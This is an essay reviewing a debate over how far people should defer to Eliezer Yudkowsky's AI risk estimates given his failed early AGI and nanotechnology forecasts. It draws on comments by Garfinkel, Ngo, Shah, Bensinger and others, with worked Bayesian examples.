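One commenter argued that disavowing an opinion doesn't erase a bad prediction from a person's record. Habryka replied that it still matters whether the person has learned from it, since we would trust Yudkowsky less if he had blamed the mistake on bad luck and said he'd reason the same way again. Both seem right to me. The prediction still counts, but how much weight I'd give it in judging him now depends on what he learned. Garfinkel similarly asks whether there is reason to think that someone won't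 repeat a kind of mistake. His example is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who publicly dismissed much of the concern about AI risk, later changed his mind, and wrote about why he had been dismissive and what he had learned. Garfinkel counts that in favour of Karnofsky's future judgement.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had not done the same for the plan, because he remembered Yudkowsky's retrospective writing as regret about alignment (the problem of giving an AI the right goals) and not about the forecast. Bensinger disagreed, pointing to a 20,000-word series of essays from 2008 that includes *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He asked what specific error Garfinkel still wanted Yudkowsky to write about.

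*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* supports Garfinkel. The embarrassing error Yudkowsky confesses there is that he "took a mysterious view of morality", and he describes his younger self trying to argue that a superintelligence would be moral. That mistake was serious, and arguably more dangerous than getting a date wrong. But a reader could accept the whole confession and still believe that a few brilliant programmers would finish an AGI by 2010.

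Yudkowsky came closer to addressing the forecasting error in a dialogue published in December 2021, six months before Garfinkel's post. In it he brings up the dates that "a certain teenaged futurist", his younger self, gave in 1999 for seed AI and nanotechnological war. In his defence, he says that almost nobody in that circle was putting probabilities on forecasts then, and that he had not yet read the research on cognitive biases. He also praises his younger self for being wrong in a way that he could notice, instead of hiding behind a wide and dignified range of dates. But he describes the thinking behind such dates as "basically bad". Habryka read the passage as a straightforward admission, and it shows that Garfinkel's claim was too sweeping.

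The admission covers only Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, though, which gave a date for seed AI without saying who would build it. It leaves out his bolder 2001 forecast, in which he expected his own team to build it about ten years sooner. The dialogue draws lessons about probabilities, biases and embarrassment, but hardly touches Garfinkel's main worry, that Yudkowsky overrates his own insights into AI. The nearest thing to a correction is Yudkowsky's later statement, noted by Bensinger, that he had underestimated the competence of elites. If the plan looked feasible because he had a low opinion of the competition, he has at least given up one reason for believing in it.

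Changes in Yudkowsky's later forecasts would be better evidence than any essay. Bensinger suspected that if someone had surveyed effective altruists worried about AI risk in 2010 or 2014, Yudkowsky would have given later dates for AGI than the others. His forecast for when computers would master the board game Go, for instance, was later than the researcher Carl Shulman's. When Bensinger joined MIRI, it usually said the risk was high because alignment would take a long time to solve, not because AGI was imminent. This is one colleague's recollection and suspicion, but if he's right, Yudkowsky had stopped expecting AGI unusually soon, and the missed date of 2010 is weak evidence about his later timelines. He might still have been too sure of his theories, since a person can push back the date of AGI by decades and remain just as certain about what it will do.

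## How much should the episode change whom people defer to?

A failed forecast is weaker evidence about a forecaster when someone went looking for it. A commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* illustrated this with Alice, an imaginary woman whom everyone considers extremely moral. Someone hires an investigator to find as many of her bad deeds as possible, publishes the list, and tells her admirers to reconsider. But they never thought she was faultless, and if they expected a determined investigator to find worse, the list should improve their opinion of her. The commenter wanted to know how hard Garfinkel had searched, how many failures such a search would normally find, and what successes he had left out.

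Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a forecaster is unusually overconfident (all the numbers here are invented). She picks one of his big predictions at random and finds a bad miss. If a random pick turns up a bad miss 50% of the time with overconfident forecasters and 20% of the time with others, her probability rises to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.20), or about 71%.

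Now suppose she searches his whole career for a bad miss. Most long careers contain one, so she would find it 95% of the time if he is overconfident and 70% of the time if he isn't. Finding one raises her probability that he is overconfident only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. Finding none would have lowered it to about 14%, so a short list of misses can count in Alice's favour.

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted reflections describing how he found his examples. A few years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list threads to learn the history of the AI risk community, and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he'd realised. Meanwhile, he kept seeing the claim that it was exceptionally good. When he wrote the post, he tried to name the belief about technology that had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, using the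 examples that came to mind first. He then doubted that he could defend this choice, and called the examples cherry-picked because he didn't want to spend the time on a full count.

On this account, the AGI plan is better evidence than the 58% figure suggests. Building an AI was the institute's official purpose for years, so any fair survey of Yudkowsky's career would include the plan, and Garfinkel didn't have to search thousands of stray remarks to find it. With the invented numbers, the right figure for the plan alone is between 58% and 71%.

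The nanotechnology forecast adds less evidence than a second miss normally would. If the two misses were independent and the reader had searched for both, her probability would rise from 58% to 65%. If one mistake produced both, it would stay at 58%. The right figure is probably closer to 58%, since the same fear of nanotechnology led to both.

Garfinkel claimed in his reflections that the post gave evidence of Yudkowsky's overconfidence "at each stage of his career". A commenter objected that the two clear examples both came from the same, very early stage. For the later stages Garfinkel has only the disputed examples, and after two commenters gave a more favourable reading of the one about coherence arguments, he said he might drop it. He reasonably points out that forecasts about transformative technology take decades to settle. That explains why his clear cases are old and why evidence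 about the older Yudkowsky is scarce, but it doesn't show that the older Yudkowsky is overconfident.

It would also help to know what the same search would find in other people's careers. Habryka was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, and Garfinkel agreed that the objection was worth thinking about, but nobody in the discussion tried to write one. So the example's 70% chance of finding a bad miss in a well-calibrated person's career could easily be too high or too low.

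### Originality and calibration

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called Garfinkel's thesis "transparently false" and thought that Yudkowsky's mixed record didn't support it. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and thought most of his rivals had cleaner records only because they had never made any big claims. For people who break new ground, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that people should allow for it, but thought they should still move further towards the general direction of Yudkowsky's views than towards almost anyone else's.

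Garfinkel answered that Ngo had conflated whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, which Garfinkel didn't dispute, with whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. By 2022 the effective altruism community already took AI risk seriously, so Garfinkel thought it mostly needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%, and originality doesn't help much with that. He later gave the example of the physicist who first developed the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics. If that physicist were still alive, he wouldn't necessarily be the best judge of whether the theory is true. Pioneers have usually thought about their subject for longest, but they may also be attached to their theories. Other things being equal, Garfinkel would defer to them somewhat more than to others.

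Garfinkel didn't think Yudkowsky's influence gave people much more reason to defer to him. Suppose Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky would deserve just as much deference as he does now. One commenter disagreed, arguing that someone who keeps doing things that turn out to matter has shown some ability to tell what matters. That seems right, but skill at choosing problems is different from skill at forecasting.

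Ngo also worried about how people compare forecasters' records. Some forecasters report what their own model implies, while others blend their own view with everybody else's. The second group will look better calibrated even if they have contributed nothing. If everyone then defers to them, the result is another kind of deference cascade, and the original thinkers lose their influence. This may partly excuse the 2001 forecast, because Yudkowsky had said that he simply based his guess on the argument that seemed best to him. But a donor who took its dates of 2008 or 2010 at face value would still have been misled, so anyone using such a forecast has to combine it with other people's views.

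### Do the exact numbers matter?

Ngo thought that correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence would rarely change a decision. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice what they should be, he would say 90% when he should say 45%, which would be a terrible result for a forecaster. But a funder choosing among grants in a field like AI alignment already faces so much uncertainty that a factor of two would seldom change whether to approve one. Knowing which considerations to look at is more useful, and Ngo thought Yudkowsky was very good at finding those.

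Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, called this too "research-centric". People whose job is to come up with new ideas can treat Yudkowsky as a source of them, but people who have to make decisions now need the numbers. Shah asked whether funders should move nearly all of their biosecurity money to AI. Work to prevent a pandemic from causing human extinction only matters if AI doesn't kill everyone. Shah took Yudkowsky's probability of doom to be about 99.99%, so the biosecurity work would matter in only one future in 10,000, which cuts its value 10,000-fold. Shah's own probability was below 50%, which cuts it by less than half.

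Shah got the 99.99% figure second-hand. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was less extreme, and another commenter put it at about 95%, explaining that Yudkowsky gives the higher number for the case "without miracles". At 95% the discount is 20-fold, which is much smaller than 10,000-fold but still ten times Shah's upper limit.

The two sides are closer than they look from the numbers. Ngo's correction halves the probability of doom, from nearly 100% to about 50%, which makes little difference to the case for working on AI. But it also raises the probability of survival 5,000-fold, from 0.01% to 50%, and the value of biosecurity work depends on survival.

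However, the huge discount applies only to somebody who defers to Yudkowsky almost completely. A funder who gives 30% weight to his estimate of 99.99% and 70% to an estimate of 50% gets about a 35% chance of survival, which implies a discount of just under 3-fold. At 90% weight, the discount is about 20-fold. Small changes in weight therefore make little difference for a funder who already listens to several people, as Ngo supposed, but a large difference for the newcomers Garfinkel worried about, who may have relied on one person for nearly all their views.

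Ngo objected to the biosecurity example for a different reason. He inferred that Yudkowsky also thinks extra money for AI safety would achieve very little, so a funder can't accept Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger and ignore his pessimism about the remedies. Ngo wanted people to defer to a whole worldview, a connected set of beliefs about how AI will develop and what would help. Shah replied that Yudkowsky's worldview does justify some expensive projects, such as paying the relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week engaging with the arguments.

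They also tried to quantify the value of Shah's odder proposal for an organisation dedicated to fixing Yudkowsky's health problems. Ngo assumed that its value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims. He gave those claims a 10% chance and supposed that Yudkowsky would give them 90%. If every other researcher agreed with Ngo, someone who ignored Yudkowsky would use 0.1. Someone who halved Yudkowsky's confidence and then gave him 30% of the weight would get 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2. The disagreement over how much to defer to Yudkowsky would therefore change the organisation's estimated value by only a factor of about two.

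Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness, and his argument was the stronger one. Ngo's calculation compares the chances that Yudkowsky is right but leaves out how much good the organisation would do if he were. By the same method, if supporters of a deworming charity were 70% sure of their case and a critic was 50% sure, they could disagree about its value by at most a factor of 1.4. But one of them might think it 100 times as useful as the alternative.

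### Judging people by their advice

Ngo then explained that he would work out what each worldview recommends and look for a compromise between the recommendations, rather than average anyone's estimates. Shah restated this as choosing some people to defer to, giving each a weight, and spending money or time on each person's recommendations in proportion to that weight. Ngo accepted the summary with some changes. Shah pointed out that the weights still mattered, because lowering Yudkowsky's from 0.5 to 0.3 would move 20% of the resources elsewhere.

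Ngo expected bargaining to soften the effect. People with different worldviews care most about different decisions, so each group can give way on those it considers unimportant. For example, Yudkowsky's supporters might get some of the time in a course for promising researchers and leave the biosecurity budget alone. Shah answered that every group wants more money and more people, and that bargaining can't create either. Doubling the share given to Yudkowsky's worldview from 10% to 20% could mean sending twice as many newcomers to study his approach.

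Ngo thought that how much to defer to someone should ideally depend on how well their past recommendations would have worked out, with their record of predictions only a proxy for this. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend the same work as someone who gives it 90%. Ngo thought Yudkowsky did well by this standard because his main effect had been to get people working on alignment much earlier. Shah thought the effect was probably good but was less sure of its size. Several machine learning researchers had dismissed AI risk to him as a crazy idea of Yudkowsky's, and he thought others might have started the field anyway. He considered past advice the best guide to a person's future usefulness but also the hardest to assess, and would combine it with the person's beliefs.

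Judging people by their advice does not help Yudkowsky with the AGI plan, though, because the plan was a recommendation as well as a forecast. He was asking donors and programmers to help a very small team build a superintelligence. For the reasons Wei Dai gave in 2025, that advice looks worse than a forecast that got the date wrong. Anyone who adopts Ngo's test should therefore count the plan against Yudkowsky's early strategic judgement and the alignment research he inspired in his favour.

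Ngo later wrote a fuller theory of deference. Based on it, he was more willing to defer when giving away money than when advising people on what to work on, because he was most excited about people who act on their own strong worldviews.

### Less deference, or more people

Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, reached a similar position. He thought that people in effective altruism deferred far too much, on economics and careers as well as AI, and should spend much more time building their own models. He thought Yudkowsky should get "a relatively high fraction of the deference pie", but that the pie should be much smaller. If a newcomer bases 80% of her opinion on other people's judgement and gives Yudkowsky a quarter of that, he determines 20% of her opinion. If she cuts the total to 30% and gives him half, he determines only 15%. Bensinger could therefore agree with Garfinkel that people were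 deferring to Yudkowsky too much, while still ranking Yudkowsky well above the average researcher.

His advice suits people who have the time to follow it. A funder who must choose next month between biosecurity and AI can't become an expert in both first, and will have to rely on somebody else's judgment.

Another commenter asked whether anyone should defer heavily to one person, even the one with the best record. The average of several experts' estimates is often more accurate than the best expert's estimate, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If ten experts make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is about a third as large, so one expert would have to be about three times as accurate as the others to match it.

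Experts on AI risk don't make independent errors, however. They read the same essays, and many of them entered the field because they were already worried. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, averaging ten of them reduces the typical error by only about a quarter, and one unusually good thinker could plausibly beat the group. Support for Yudkowsky has the same problem. One commenter suggested counting Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who came to the field much later than Yudkowsky and had reached about the same probability of doom for similar reasons. Someone replied that MIRI was unlikely to have chosen a director who disagreed with Yudkowsky, so Soares's agreement wasn't much independent evidence.

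Even some of Yudkowsky's admirers did not adopt his probability estimates. One commenter considered him the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, and still among the top ten in 2022. But the commenter also thought he had always been overconfident, and advised readers to move towards "we're probably doomed" but not as far as 99%.

### What Garfinkel took back

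In his reflections under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that readers could fairly call his central thesis "importantly under-supported". He believed that Yudkowsky's bad predictions at least cancelled out his long study of the subject and his part in creating it, but had hardly tried to show this. He said that in a second version he would either argue for that claim or present the post only as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are.

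The concession is large because Garfinkel left out the step from a bad record to a particular amount of deference. The AGI plan can show that Yudkowsky was once much too confident about AI, but not that this exactly offsets twenty more years of thinking about the subject. Garfinkel needed the second claim to put Yudkowsky level with other established researchers.

Garfinkel still held that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss such records in public. He also stood by his claim that many people defer to Yudkowsky, citing the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity", which contained no significant new arguments. Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the months and years before that post. Another commenter doubted that many who shared Yudkowsky's views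 had read the most recent of these arguments, a set of very long and poorly organised conversations. Someone can also read Yudkowsky's arguments and still rely on him to judge how strong they are.

Garfinkel thought that track records should matter more to some people than to others. People who have studied the arguments closely have less need to defer, and so less need to know who has been right before. But if he had only ten hours to think about the risks of nanotechnology, with no training in chemistry or engineering, he might spend most of that time finding out what different people believed and how much weight to give each of them.
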